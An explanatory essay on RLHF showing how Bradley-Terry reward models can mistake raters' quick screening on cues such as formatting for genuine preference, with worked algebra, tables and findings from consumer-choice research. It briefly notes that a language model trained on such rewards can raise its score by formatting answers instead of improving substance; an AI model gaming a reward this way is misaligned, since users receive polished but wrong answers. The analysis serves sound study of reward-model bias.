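# How reward models mistake raters' screening for preference

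## Preference comparisons, reward models and screening

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to score any answer, and the developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It rests on the easily overlooked assumption that the rater read both answers properly before choosing one.

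Suppose the prompt asks why the monthly payment on a loan goes up when the borrower picks a shorter term. Answer A explains it correctly (the same debt, fewer instalments) in a single block of text. Answer B has a heading, bullet points and key words in bold, but wrongly attributes the whole increase to higher interest rates on short loans. The rater, who has a long queue, glances at A, takes it for a careless draft and rules it out, then skims B, finds nothing alarming and chooses it. The dataset records the prompt with B as chosen and A as rejected. The record would be the same if the rater had read both answers closely and thought B was better.

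### From a vote to a score

Some rating interfaces collect more than a choice between two answers. Raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude placed each pair on an eight-point scale that did not allow ties, while the public evaluation site Chatbot Arena let voters declare a tie. But almost everyone reduces these judgements to a chosen and a rejected answer before training, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. Even the full scale records only how strongly the rater favoured the chosen answer. A written critique might reveal that the rater never finished reading the rejected answer, but developers make little use of critiques.

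The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a number u. The Bradley-Terry model then sets the probability that answer a beats answer b at

P(a over b) = σ(u_a − u_b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives one half, and a large positive gap gives a probability close to one. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds. An answer that wins 75% of the time has odds of three to one, so its score is log 3 ≈ 1.10 above its rival's. A 90% win rate means odds of nine to one and a gap of about 2.20. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

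The scores are fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. For a single pair, the loss to minimise is −log σ(u_chosen − u_rejected), which Lambert derives from the formula in *Lecture 2* of the same course. Suppose four raters compare the same two answers and three of them pick a. Write d for the gap u_a − u_b. The total loss is 3·log(1 + e^(−d)) + log(1 + e^d), and its slope is σ(d) − 3(1 − σ(d)), which reaches zero where σ(d) = 3/4, at d = 1.10. The fit reproduces the raters' win rate for a, and would do so whatever their reasons for picking a. This is logistic regression on score differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes it the same way and advises reading the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a more complex feedback process.

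Real datasets seldom have four votes on one pair. Chatbot Arena, which ranks whole language models with this formula, had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that in reward modelling, an answer is usually compared with only one other, once. That is far too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer, so the reward model has to predict scores from features of the text. It is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. If raters keep choosing tidy answers, the model learns to associate tidiness with a higher score, and it applies this to answers that no rater has seen.

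What would have to be true of raters for the scores to measure what they value? Sun and colleagues set out a sufficient list:

1. Every answer has a fixed utility.
2. The rater forms an evaluation of both answers, each equal to the utility plus some personal bias, and picks the higher.
3. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the same one for every pair.

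The Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. The loan rater breaks the second condition because they never evaluated A's explanation. Counting the glance as a very large bias against A would not save the model, because that bias depends on how the answer looks, which the third condition rules out.

The developers then use the fitted score as a training target. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the average reward minus a KL penalty. The penalty is a weight τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from its starting point. A smaller τ means stronger optimization. A simpler method, best-of-N, does not change the language model. It draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. With either method, if the reward model gives extra points for formatting, the system can raise its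 score by formatting its answers.

### Valuing a cue and screening on it

Utility is a number that sums up how much a person values an option, with all its features taken together. Lambert traces the idea from the Port-Royal Logic of 1662 to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved in 1947 that a single utility function can represent any preferences that obey a few axioms. Lambert thinks that essentially none of those axioms hold for the people who rate AI answers, since their preferences drift, depend on framing and have many dimensions. The Bradley-Terry model nonetheless uses a single utility, explaining every choice by the difference between the two options' scores.

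People who read such scores as values usually have a compensatory rule in mind, under which enough of one good feature makes up for a lack of another. *Jack All Trades or Master of One* (2006) defines a noncompensatory rule in consumer choice as one under which a good value on one attribute cannot make up for a poor value on another. The two rules can lead to different choices when the answers change. If the explanation in answer A becomes clearer and fuller, a rater who likes formatting but trades it off against substance will switch to A at some point. The rater who rejected A at a glance will not switch, however good the explanation gets, because this rater does not read it. If A is put into neat bullet points, the hasty rater will start to compare the two explanations.

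That rater was screening, which means discarding options by a cue before comparing the rest. A cue is a feature that a person can check quickly, such as length, formatting or an early error. The options that survive form the consideration set. *Consider or Choose?* (Akchen and Mitrofanov, 2023) gives the example of a traveller on a booking site who filters by rating, price and star class, cuts five hundred hotels to three, and only then compares those three. This two-stage process is called screen-then-choose. When there are only two answers, screening alone can decide the result, because if one answer fails the screen, the other wins without a comparison.

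Utility misattribution is the mistake of counting an effect of screening as value that the rater places on the cue. For example, an answer may win a vote because its formatting led the rater to exclude the other answer from the comparison, and a reward model may then count that vote as evidence that the rater values the formatting. Rewarding formatting can also be accurate, since bullet points can make an answer easier to use and a rater may knowingly prefer them.

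The screening rate, λ, is the probability that a rater screens on the cue in a given comparison. The quality gap, Δ, is the difference in value that the rater would see in a full comparison, measured on the same log-odds scale as the scores. A Δ of 1.10 in favour of A means that raters who read both answers would pick A three times in four. The cue bonus is the extra score that a fitted single-utility model gives an answer for passing the screen. Its size depends on both λ and Δ.

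### Tversky, Manski and the wrong set of options

Marketing researchers were writing about such reduced sets of options by 1969, when Howard and Sheth called them evoked sets. In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky formalized screening in a theory he named elimination by aspects. Each option is a set of aspects, and each aspect has a weight. The person selects an aspect with probability proportional to its weight, eliminates every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left, without trading one aspect off against another.

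Under the theory, screening two answers can produce the same data as weighing everything in them. Suppose A and B differ in only two aspects: A is correct, with weight 1, and B is well formatted, with weight 3. The rater has a 3/4 chance of selecting formatting first, which eliminates A, and a 1/4 chance of selecting correctness first, which eliminates B. B therefore wins 75% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry fit puts B's score 1.10 above A's. Raters who weighed everything in both answers and found B better by 1.10 would have produced the same difference in scores.

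A weight of 3 on formatting measures how readily formatting comes up as a reason to throw an answer out. It does not measure how much correctness the rater would exchange for formatting, although later training treats the score as that rate of exchange. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) gives some support to reading the weight as a kind of value, because it shows that Tversky's model is related to the ordinary logit model, with utility maximization built in. But in this version the person maximizes utility when choosing the next aspect to eliminate by, and the option that remains need not have the highest total.

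Choices among three options can distinguish elimination by aspects from an ordinary logit model. Kohli and Jedidi use an example from Debreu, in which a buyer slightly prefers a Beethoven symphony to a Debussy suite and the shop then adds a second, equally good recording of the symphony. Under elimination by aspects, the two Beethoven recordings split their share, at about a quarter each, and the Debussy becomes the most likely purchase, with just under half. In an ordinary logit model, adding a third option cannot reverse the order of the first two. A dataset of isolated pairs contains no three-way choices, so it cannot be used to test for this reversal.

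The economist Charles Manski supplied the more general formulation. Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, separated the chance of choosing an option from a given set from the chance that the person is choosing from that set at all:

P(i) = Σ_C P(i | C) · Q(C).

Here Q(C) is the probability that C is the consideration set, P(i | C) is the probability of picking option i from C, and the sum runs over all the sets the person might consider. Two answers give three non-empty sets: both answers, the first alone, and the second alone. Reading Bradley-Terry scores as the values a rater found in a full comparison assumes that Q is 1 for the set of both answers and 0 for the other two.

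Manski was concerned with estimating choice models. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) raised the same concern about reward learning in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, where they asked what a robot would infer from a shopper who buys the flashy packet of peanuts only because they didn't notice the cheaper one.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) addresses a similar problem, raters' limited attention. It writes the log-odds of a vote as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value between the two answers, β measures how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a default, such as a pull towards familiar formats. A vote near 50–50 can then mean that the answers are close in value, or that they differ a great deal in a way that is hard to notice. Screening instead makes votes lopsided in favour of the cue. In Xing's notation, a screened comparison would look roughly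 like β = 0 with a large η, so the default would determine the vote and the label would carry no information about quality.

One of Xing's results applies here. Suppose attention is the same for all pairs, each answer has a fixed amount, and the default for a pair is the difference between the two answers' amounts. Then Bradley-Terry scores fit the votes perfectly, and each score is the answer's value times β, plus its fixed amount. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the scores contain only value. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that the Bradley-Terry fit recovers the choice probabilities when some set of scores can reproduce them, and otherwise gives the closest probabilities that scores can produce. In both cases the fit depends on how often each answer wins, whatever the reasons for winning.

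The claim to examine is therefore narrow. A label is the same whether an answer lost on its merits or was never weighed, and a reward model that assumes a full comparison will assign the cue value that the rater never gave it. How often raters of AI answers screen is a separate empirical question, and there is little direct evidence on it. The claim also raises the identification problem of whether any number of labels could, in principle, distinguish the two explanations. A million votes on the two loan answers would fix B's win rate to about three decimal places without showing how many voters had read A.

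## Why people screen options, and whether raters of AI answers do

How many voters had read answer A depends on how each of them ruled answers out. Psychologists and marketing researchers have described several rules people use for this, and different rules can lead to different winners from the same answers. For example, the loan question might also have an answer C that uses headings and bullet points and explains the higher payment correctly, but misstates the size of the loan in its opening line.

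| Answer | Well formatted | Sound opening | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | yes |

A rater can check the formatting and the opening line in a few seconds but has to read the whole answer to check the explanation. In this example, a rater who read all three answers closely would pick A, which explains the payment correctly and contains no slip.

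### Four rules applied to three answers

*Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009) reviews 132 articles on how consumers decide which products to consider, and defines the main rules they use. Under a conjunctive rule, a person sets a minimum for every feature and discards any option that falls below one of them. Some minimums can be so low that every option passes. If the rater insists on good formatting and a sound opening but sets no minimum for the explanation, the rater discards A and C and picks B without reading its explanation.

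A disjunctive rule is more lenient because an option passes if it does well enough on any one feature. A rater who keeps every answer with either good formatting or a sound opening keeps all three answers, reads them and picks A.

Under a lexicographic rule, the rater ranks the features by importance, compares the options on the top feature, and moves to the next feature only to break ties. If the rater ranks formatting first and the opening second, B and C tie ahead of A on formatting, and B wins on its opening. If the rater ranks the explanation first, they have to read everything. A and C then tie ahead of B, and A wins on its opening. So a lexicographic rater may be hasty or thorough, depending on which feature they rank first.

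Tversky's elimination by aspects picks the order of the checks at random, favouring those with more weight. If formatting has weight 3, a sound opening 2 and a correct explanation 1, the rater starts with formatting half the time and eliminates A. B, which has the sound opening, then beats C, which has the correct explanation, two times in three. One time in three the rater starts with the opening and eliminates C. B, which has the formatting, then beats A, which has the correct explanation, three times in four. One time in six the rater starts with the explanation and eliminates B, and C then beats A three times in five. Altogether, B wins about 58% of the time, C 27%, and A, the best of the three, 15%.

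People also combine these rules, for example by keeping an answer if it is either well formatted with a sound opening or plain but very short. An observer can rarely tell which rule someone used. Hauser and colleagues point out that even a researcher who knows exactly which options survived cannot distinguish a conjunctive rule from elimination by aspects in a fixed order.

An additive score can also imitate some of these rules. If an answer gets 9 points for formatting, 3 for a sound opening and 1 for a correct explanation, then B scores 12, C scores 10 and A scores 4, the same order that the lexicographic rater with formatting first would produce. Adding up points is normally a compensatory rule, but with these weights a sound opening and a correct explanation together can't make up for missing formatting. Some researchers therefore restrict the additive model they test, typically so that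 no feature can be more than four times as important as another. In a study of handheld GPS devices, screening rules predicted people's consideration sets better than this restricted model did, while an unrestricted additive model did almost as well as the best screening rule.

The two kinds of model can still lead to opposite decisions. In the same GPS study, the additive model estimated a higher average value for the Magellan brand than for Garmin, so it predicted that changing a device's brand from Garmin to Magellan would raise its market share. In the screening model, only 12% of respondents screened on brand, and 82% of those preferred Garmin. Brand did not affect whether the other 88% considered a device, so this model predicted that the same change would lose buyers. The screening model also predicted a held-out task better, so it is probably more reliable here, though the study covered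 only one product category and its setting favoured screening.

### What people look at before they choose

Because final choices reveal little about the decision rule behind them, some researchers also record how people search for information. In this method, called process tracing, researchers track which pieces of information someone looks at while deciding, or ask them to think aloud as they decide.

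The best-known result is that people tend to weigh good points against bad ones when they have two alternatives, but switch to rules such as elimination by aspects or the conjunctive rule when they have many. They then weigh up only the options that are left, if they weigh anything at all. *Contingent Decision Behavior* (Payne, 1982), a review of such experiments, reports this switch in 17 of the 18 participants in Payne's 1976 study and 14 of the 25 in a 1978 study by Payne and Braunstein. Olshavsky also found in 1979 that the choice of strategy depended on the number of alternatives.

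Adding features to each option had a weaker effect. Payne's 1976 participants did not change their strategy when the descriptions got longer. Olshavsky's participants also kept the same rule, but became more selective about which features they processed. This matters for AI answers because a longer answer gives raters more to read about one option but doesn't increase the number of options.

Later work on consumers found that most people use simple rules. In a study at MIT that Hauser and colleagues describe, respondents sorted 100 descriptions of cars into those they would consider, those they would not, and those they were unsure about. They were filmed as they sorted the first 50 in silence and the rest while commenting aloud, and independent judges then classified their decision rules. The judges found that 76% used a cognitively simple rule, and 87% of respondents took less than eight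 seconds per car. Because the task asked people to screen, it shows how they screen but gives little evidence of how often they would do so unprompted.

Other studies in the same review give similar figures. Shao (2006) found that 89% of people choosing an air conditioner screened and 67% used two stages. Gilbride and Allenby (2004) had no record of how people searched, so they inferred the rules from choices among six cameras, with the option of choosing none. They estimated that 92% of their respondents had probably screened by a noncompensatory rule. Six options is much closer than 100 to the number raters face, although the estimate depends on the statistical model used.

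### What happens to the cue after screening

If a rater discards the badly formatted answers and then compares the rest, does formatting still count in the comparison? The psychologist Lee Roy Beach developed image theory, which treats screening as a separate stage that determines which options a person chooses from. *Broadening the Definition of Decision Making* sets out the theory and argues that decision research had concentrated on the choice and largely overlooked how people arrive at the options they choose from.

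*The effects of screening and task partitioning upon evaluations of decision options* (Van Zee, Paluchowski and Beach, 1992) reports seven experiments on how people use screening information after the screening is done. Early information generally counted for less than late information, whether or not anyone had screened. When something other than screening split the task into two parts, early information had almost no effect on evaluations, but repeating it restored its influence. After unattractive options had been screened out, people ignored the early information even when it was repeated, whether they or someone else had done the screening.

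Chakravarti, Janiszewski and Ülkümen (2006), in *The neglect of prescreening information*, found the same neglect in consumer choice. Participants who screened options made systematically different choices from those who did not, because they gave more weight to what they learned after screening. The researchers traced this effect to categorization in their experiments: once people have put an option in the group worth considering, they give little weight to how comfortably it passed the screen.

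If raters behave in the same way, a cue should have a large effect when one answer fails the screen and very little when both pass. A rater who weighs formatting against substance would give some credit to the better formatted of two acceptable answers, but a rater who has just screened on formatting may give it none. Neglecting a cue after screening on it can therefore also hide real preferences. A rater who values brevity and has rejected the longest answers may then overlook a difference between 150 and 300 words that would otherwise have mattered to them.

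Developers sometimes filter answers before raters see them. The finding about screening by somebody else suggests that raters who know a filter has removed unsafe answers might pay less attention to the remaining differences in safety. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI answers. The neglect may be weaker in raters, who usually have both answers on the screen from the start, whereas the information in these experiments arrived in stages.

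### Two answers are much easier than a hundred cars

The main objection to applying this to raters is that they often see only two answers. Payne's participants weighed up the alternatives when they had only two. Hauser and colleagues list small choice sets, few features and low time pressure among the conditions that make simple rules less likely. They also report that when a choice set is small and its options have opposite strengths, people find the decision harder and weigh the options more carefully. The loan pair, in which one answer has better substance and the other has better formatting, is such a case, at least for a rater who has read enough to notice the substance.

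Comparison may discourage screening. In *Image theory and the appraisal of employee performance*, people deciding on a promotion screened on the employee's bad behaviour alone, while people judging performance let good behaviour make up for bad. When the experimenters introduced a contrast between employees, people stopped screening for the promotion decision. Screening returned when people were instructed not to compare employees. Showing raters two AI answers side by side also encourages them to compare.

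This serious objection probably rules out the idea that raters screen pairs as readily as shoppers screen televisions. But people who compare two options do not necessarily look at everything. Schmalhofer, Albert and colleagues (1986), in *Process Traces of Binary Choices*, had 28 students choose a magazine subscription from each of 15 pairs. Eleven features, such as the price and the number of articles on politics, were hidden behind little doors, which the students could open as they liked. They opened 5.97 doors on average, and only two of the 28 looked at nearly everything. They opened more doors when the two magazines had more features in common. In a second experiment, 42 students opened about eight doors when they had to identify the magazines by name, but only five or six when they had to choose one.

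Bockenholt, Albert and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of Attractiveness, Dominance, and Attribute Differences on Information Acquisition*, found much the same with 16 students and 84 pairs of holiday destinations. The students looked at about five of ten attributes on average, and the median for individual students ranged from one to seven. They stopped sooner when the differences were large, and when one destination was at least as good on everything. To explain this, the study uses a model in which a person looks at one attribute at a time, adds up the differences, and stops as soon as

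|Σ (v(x_i) − v(y_i))| ≥ k.

Here v(x_i) is how attractive option x is on attribute i, the sum covers the attributes inspected so far, and k is the lead the person needs before choosing.

The threshold k can decide the loan vote. Suppose B leads by 3 points on formatting, A leads by 5 on explanation, and the rater checks formatting first. If k = 3, the rater stops there and picks B. If k = 6, the rater goes on to the explanation, has nothing left to inspect after that, and picks A, which is ahead by 2. Bockenholt and colleagues note that a low threshold works like the lexicographic rule, while a high one amounts to adding up all the differences.

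For a cue that an answer either has or lacks, stopping early can produce the same labels as screening. If only one answer has the cue, the rater picks it without reading the rest. If both have it or both lack it, the rater goes on to the content. The difference is that the rater who stops early does value formatting, at 3 points on their own scale, so a reward model should give it some credit. But the model would be wrong to weight formatting above the explanation, which this rater never read.

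The experiments provide evidence about skipping features, but not about skipping whole options. Each door or button revealed the same feature of both options, so nobody could discard one magazine and read only about the other. Looking also took little effort, since a student had only to open a door. Reading a few hundred words of explanation and checking the reasoning takes much more work, so it seems reasonable to expect more skipping, though this is an extrapolation.

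The way the page presents information may also encourage screening. Payne discusses Slovic's principle that people mostly use information in the form they see it and discount anything they have to infer or hold in memory. A rater can see bullet points immediately but has to work out whether an explanation is correct. Payne also reports that people compare options feature by feature more when choosing between them than when rating each one separately. A side-by-side page would then encourage raters to compare answers, starting with whichever features are easiest to line up.

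Wright found in 1974 that people short of time give more weight to negative information. In a 1981 study by Ben Zur and Breznitz, hurried people choosing between pairs of gambles spent more of their time on how much they could lose and how likely a loss was. A hurried rater might likewise look for a reason to reject an answer, and an error in the opening line is the easiest one to find. Payne thought in 1982 that nobody could yet tell whether time pressure also changed the rule people used to combine information. Hauser and colleagues, writing in 2009, list time pressure among the conditions that make simple rules more likely.

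The objection is much weaker for rating tasks that show four or more answers. Four answers are still far fewer than the dozens of products in many consumer studies, but the amount to read grows quickly. Asking for a full ranking could discourage screening, however. Payne remarks that elimination does not necessarily reveal the second-best option, so someone who expects to need it may save effort by weighing all the options from the start. This reason does not apply to a rater who only has to name the best of four answers.

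Screening is most plausible when raters pick the best of several long answers under time pressure. When there are only two answers, the evidence better supports early stopping, where raters choose as soon as they see a difference. This should be most common with pairs that look very different at first glance.

### What is known about the raters themselves

There is much less evidence from AI rating. No published study appears to have fitted a screen-then-choose model to labels on language-model answers, so there is no direct estimate of the screening rate λ for AI rating. Any figure would have to come from consumer research, where λ depends heavily on the task.

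Most of the records that could help show whether raters screen answers are missing. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, researchers usually have the prompt, the answers and the label, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater. They seldom have the rater's time on task, breaks or workload, so they have no simple way to check whether raters rely more on quick cues towards the end of a shift. Gaze and response times could in principle help to separate screening from choosing, but standard preference datasets do not include them.

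Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also collect reports of low pay, heavy workloads and limited support in data work, conditions in which people would want to save effort. But most of the reports concern content moderation and safety labelling, and the paper says that direct evidence on preference ranking is limited. It offers the hypothesis that strain changes what raters reward and a plan for testing it, but no measurements of raters.

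There is better evidence that ratings shift when they arguably should not. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared scores for pairs of prompts with similar meanings in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. In 19.9% of these pairs the scores differed by 15 points or more, and the average difference among those was 34 points. About 27% of the raters had at least one such inconsistency. Some of the difference may be legitimate because the prompts were not identical, but probably not all of it.

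Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from answers given by people who have no opinion, preferences formed on the spot from whatever is salient, and measurement failures. Screening on a cue could look like a preference formed on the spot, since the cue is salient. It could also escape their main test, which treats consistency as the mark of a genuine preference, because a rater who rejects every unformatted answer without reading it is perfectly consistent. They concede a similar gap for raters who consistently apply their own reading of "helpful". Inconsistency therefore shows that ratings are unstable but is weak evidence for or against screening.

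Preference labels show that raters favour answers with certain features. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. This could be because raters like agreement, because they take it as a sign that the answer is right, or because disagreement gives them a quick reason to reject an answer. The correlation alone doesn't establish which of these explains the votes, and the same is true of any correlation between votes and length or formatting.

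### Saving effort, judging quality and enforcing a requirement

Raters could screen on the same cue for quite different reasons, and the reason determines whether it is a mistake for the reward model to score answers on that cue.

People screen options partly to save effort. Hauser and Wernerfelt argued in 1990 that another option is worth considering only if the expected improvement in the final choice outweighs the effort of evaluating it. This explains why a typical American buyer considers five or six car brands out of more than 350. The best of those is usually close to the best on the whole market, and it takes far less work to find. Raters may have even more reason to save effort. A shopper keeps the car, while a rater paid a flat fee per comparison gains little from discovering that a plainly formatted answer was better, unless somebody checks the work. A rater who screens out such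 answers to save effort may not care about formatting at all.

A rater may also use the cue as a sign of quality. Hauser and colleagues observe that simple rules often work because features go together in real markets. Cars with large engines tend to be roomy and luxurious, so a buyer can learn a lot from the engine alone. Similarly, if careful answers tend to be well formatted, a rater who rejects plain ones will often be right. The formatting bonus in a reward model then predicts quality to some extent, as long as the answers resemble those that the raters saw. But the rater wanted a good explanation, so adding bullet points to a bad one does not make it any more useful to them.

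Screening does reflect a preference when it enforces a requirement. If the user asked for fewer than 100 words, a rater can correctly reject a 400-word answer at a glance. In a study of mobile phones, one respondent was asked to write to a friend who would buy the phone for them. The respondent set a budget of about $2000 and a minimum of one megapixel for the camera, but said that thickness was not very important. The budget and the camera minimum are things the respondent wants, so it is correct to count them as preferences. Likewise, a short length is part of a good answer when the prompt asks for it, so the reward model should credit brevity for those prompts but not for others.

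We can separate these cases by imagining that raters receive, without any effort, a trustworthy evaluation of the full content of both answers and then choose again. Raters who were saving effort or using formatting as a clue would no longer have a reason to do so, and might now choose the plain answer. A rater who was enforcing the word limit would still reject the long one.

For decades, consumer researchers used surveys that let people mark product features as unacceptable, with mixed results. According to Hauser and colleagues, respondents would then choose products with features they had ruled out. Newer methods do better, partly because they pay people in a way that rewards truthful answers, and partly because they check a suspected rule after it has held over several choices. It is therefore worth asking raters of AI answers which cues they require, but developers need to test what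 they say. If a rater says an answer must have bullet points, the test is a pair in which the answer without them is clearly better and the rater has read both.

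## What a single-utility model learns from screened pairs

For any screening rate, we can use simple algebra to work out what a reward model would learn from raters' votes. In the simplest case, there are two answers, and each either has or lacks a cue such as neat formatting. An answer with the cue passes the screen.

In each comparison, the rater screens with probability λ. If exactly one answer passes, a rater who screens picks it without reading further. If both pass or both fail, the screen settles nothing and the rater compares the two on quality. A rater who doesn't screen always compares them on quality. (Cues such as length come in degrees, and some tasks show four answers or more, so those cases need more algebra.)

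### The odds for an answer that passes

Suppose one answer passes and the other fails. Let Δ be the quality gap in favour of the passing answer, so that Δ is negative when the passing answer is the worse one. With probability λ the rater screens, and the passing answer wins for certain. With probability 1 − λ the rater compares the two, and the passing answer wins with probability σ(Δ). Its overall win rate is therefore

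P = λ + (1 − λ)σ(Δ).

The failing answer wins only if the rater compares the two and prefers it, which has probability (1 − λ)(1 − σ(Δ)). Since σ(Δ) = e^Δ / (1 + e^Δ), the two probabilities are (e^Δ + λ) / (1 + e^Δ) and (1 − λ) / (1 + e^Δ). Dividing one by the other gives the odds:

P / (1 − P) = (e^Δ + λ) / (1 − λ).

A Bradley-Terry fit to many votes on this pair sets the score gap to the logarithm of these odds. Without screening, λ is 0 and the gap equals Δ, as it should. With screening, the gap exceeds Δ by the cue bonus:

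cue bonus = log[(1 + λe^(−Δ)) / (1 − λ)].

The bonus is positive whenever λ is positive. It is the same whether half the raters always screen or every rater screens half the time, because the fit uses only the pooled win rate.

In the loan example, suppose raters who read both answers would choose the correct but plain answer A 88% of the time. The quality gap for the formatted answer B is then −2. If raters screen in half of their comparisons, B wins all of those and 12% of the rest, or about 56% of the total. The fitted score then puts B ahead of A by 0.24, even though A would lead by 2 if raters always read both answers.

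More generally, a worse answer that passes the screen wins most of the votes against a better one that fails if Δ is above log(1 − 2λ). When raters screen a quarter of the time, the passing answer can be worse by up to 0.69 and still win. When they screen 40% of the time, it can be worse by up to 1.61, and when they screen at least half the time, it wins however much worse it is.

The formula makes strong assumptions: the screen is decisive, λ is the same for every pair, and the cue plays no part in the comparison after the screen. The last has some support from the experiments in which people neglected screening information after using it. But if raters value formatting when they compare answers, that value is already part of Δ, and only the part of the fitted gap above Δ is utility misattribution. Suppose they value it at 0.5 and the answers are otherwise equal. Then Δ is 0.5, and with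 λ = 0.5 the fitted gap is 1.46, of which 0.96 comes from screening.

### The same formula in exams and transport

Test designers use the same formula for multiple-choice questions. *Optimal item calibration in the context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test* (2024) gives the probability of a correct response as

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the examinee's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak examinees, and c is a guessing parameter. Setting c = λ, a = 1 and θ − b = Δ gives the screening formula. *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010), which applies the model to a physics test, describes c as the chance that someone with extremely low proficiency answers correctly. An examiner who ignored guessing would tend to overrate the weakest students, since some of their marks come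 from luck. A reward model that ignores screening overrates answers that pass the screen for much the same reason.

Transport planners arrived at the formula by modelling people who have only one way to travel. Gaudry and Dagenais (1979), in *The dogit model*, extended the ordinary logit model to identify these captive markets. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Multi-Modal Network Equilibrium Model with Captive Mode Choice*, rearrange the dogit formula into a captive share plus an ordinary logit share for everyone else. In their example, 15% of all travellers are captive to the car and 35% to the bus. The other half choose freely, and 60% of them take the car, so the car's total share is 15% + 30% = 45%. A planner who fitted an ordinary logit model to these totals would conclude that travellers prefer the bus, although most of those who have a choice prefer the car.

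In screened pairs, all the captives are on one side, because screening only helps the answer that passes. *Captivity and Choice in Travel-Behavior Models*, a 1980 paper in a transport engineering journal, argued that including captive travellers biases a model's coefficients and predictions, and that nobody can remove the bias afterwards. It recommended fitting choice models only to people who have a choice. The equivalent for a reward model would be to use only comparisons in which the rater read both answers, but an ordinary preference label doesn't show whether the rater did.

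### The bonus depends on the pairs

A reward model usually applies about the same formatting bonus to every prompt, but the bonus needed to reproduce the votes depends on the quality gap between the two responses.

| Screening rate λ | Bonus at Δ = −2 | Bonus at Δ = 0 | Bonus at Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 2.24 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 3.26 | 1.95 | 1.48 |

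When λ = 0.5 and the two answers are equally good (Δ = 0), the passing answer wins 75% of the votes. The fit therefore gives formatting a bonus of log 3 ≈ 1.10, although these raters ignore formatting when they compare answers.

The bonus is smaller when the passing answer is better, because that answer would have won most of the votes anyway. Screening raises its win rate from 88% to 94% at Δ = 2, but from 12% to 56% at Δ = −2, so the fitted bonus is much larger at Δ = −2. For λ = 0.5, the bonus never falls below log 2 ≈ 0.69, and it grows without limit as the passing answer gets worse.

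The fitted value falls between these numbers, at a point that depends on the mix of pairs in the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues prove that each pair counts in proportion to how often raters compare it. Suppose one developer mostly pairs formatted answers from a strong language model with plain answers from a weak one, and another mostly pairs formatted answers from the weak model with plain answers from the strong one. Even if their raters had identical values and screened equally often, the second developer's reward model would give formatting the larger bonus.

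Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. Pukdee and colleagues built synthetic data with win probabilities that no set of scores could reproduce, while keeping the best-fitting scores unchanged. As the dataset grew from 128 comparisons to 131,072, the error relative to those best-fitting scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for data that did follow the Bradley-Terry model. Because the mismatch was artificial, the size of the remaining error can't be used to estimate the error with real raters, but the experiment confirms that more data brings the model closer to the best-fitting scores and then stops helping.

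### Quality counts for less

Screening also makes the votes less sensitive to quality. Differentiating the log-odds with respect to Δ gives

e^Δ / (e^Δ + λ),

which would be 1 without screening. At λ = 0.5, a small improvement in quality moves the log-odds by 0.94 per unit at Δ = 2, by 0.67 at Δ = 0 and by only 0.21 at Δ = −2. The votes are therefore least sensitive to quality when the formatted answer is bad, which is where a developer would most want them to be informative.

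Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which a dataset records some yes-or-no outcomes wrongly. Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, study it in surveys where people misreport whether they receive food stamps. They build on an earlier result by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton. If a share α₀ of the true noes are recorded as yeses and a share α₁ of the true yeses as noes, and these errors are otherwise random, then the effect of every variable on the probability of a recorded yes shrinks to 1 − α₀ − α₁ times its true size.

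For screening, the true vote is the one the rater would have cast after a full comparison. When only one answer passes, screening turns a true loss for that answer into a recorded win with probability λ, and never turns a true win into a recorded loss. So α₀ is λ, α₁ is 0, and the effect of quality on the win probability is multiplied by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5 and Δ = 0, better quality raises the win probability at a rate of 12.5 percentage points per unit instead of 25. The effect on the log-odds falls by only a third, because a percentage point changes the log-odds more at a win probability of 75% than at 50%.

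Screening errors always favour the formatted answer. If they were unrelated to formatting, the effects of quality and formatting would shrink but keep the same ratio. Meyer and Mittag show for a linear model that if errors turn noes into yeses at high values of a variable, the coefficient on that variable goes up, other things being equal. They also found that estimators that correct for random errors made the bias worse in every case they examined where the errors were related to the variables. A developer who treated screening as random label noise would risk making the bias worse too.

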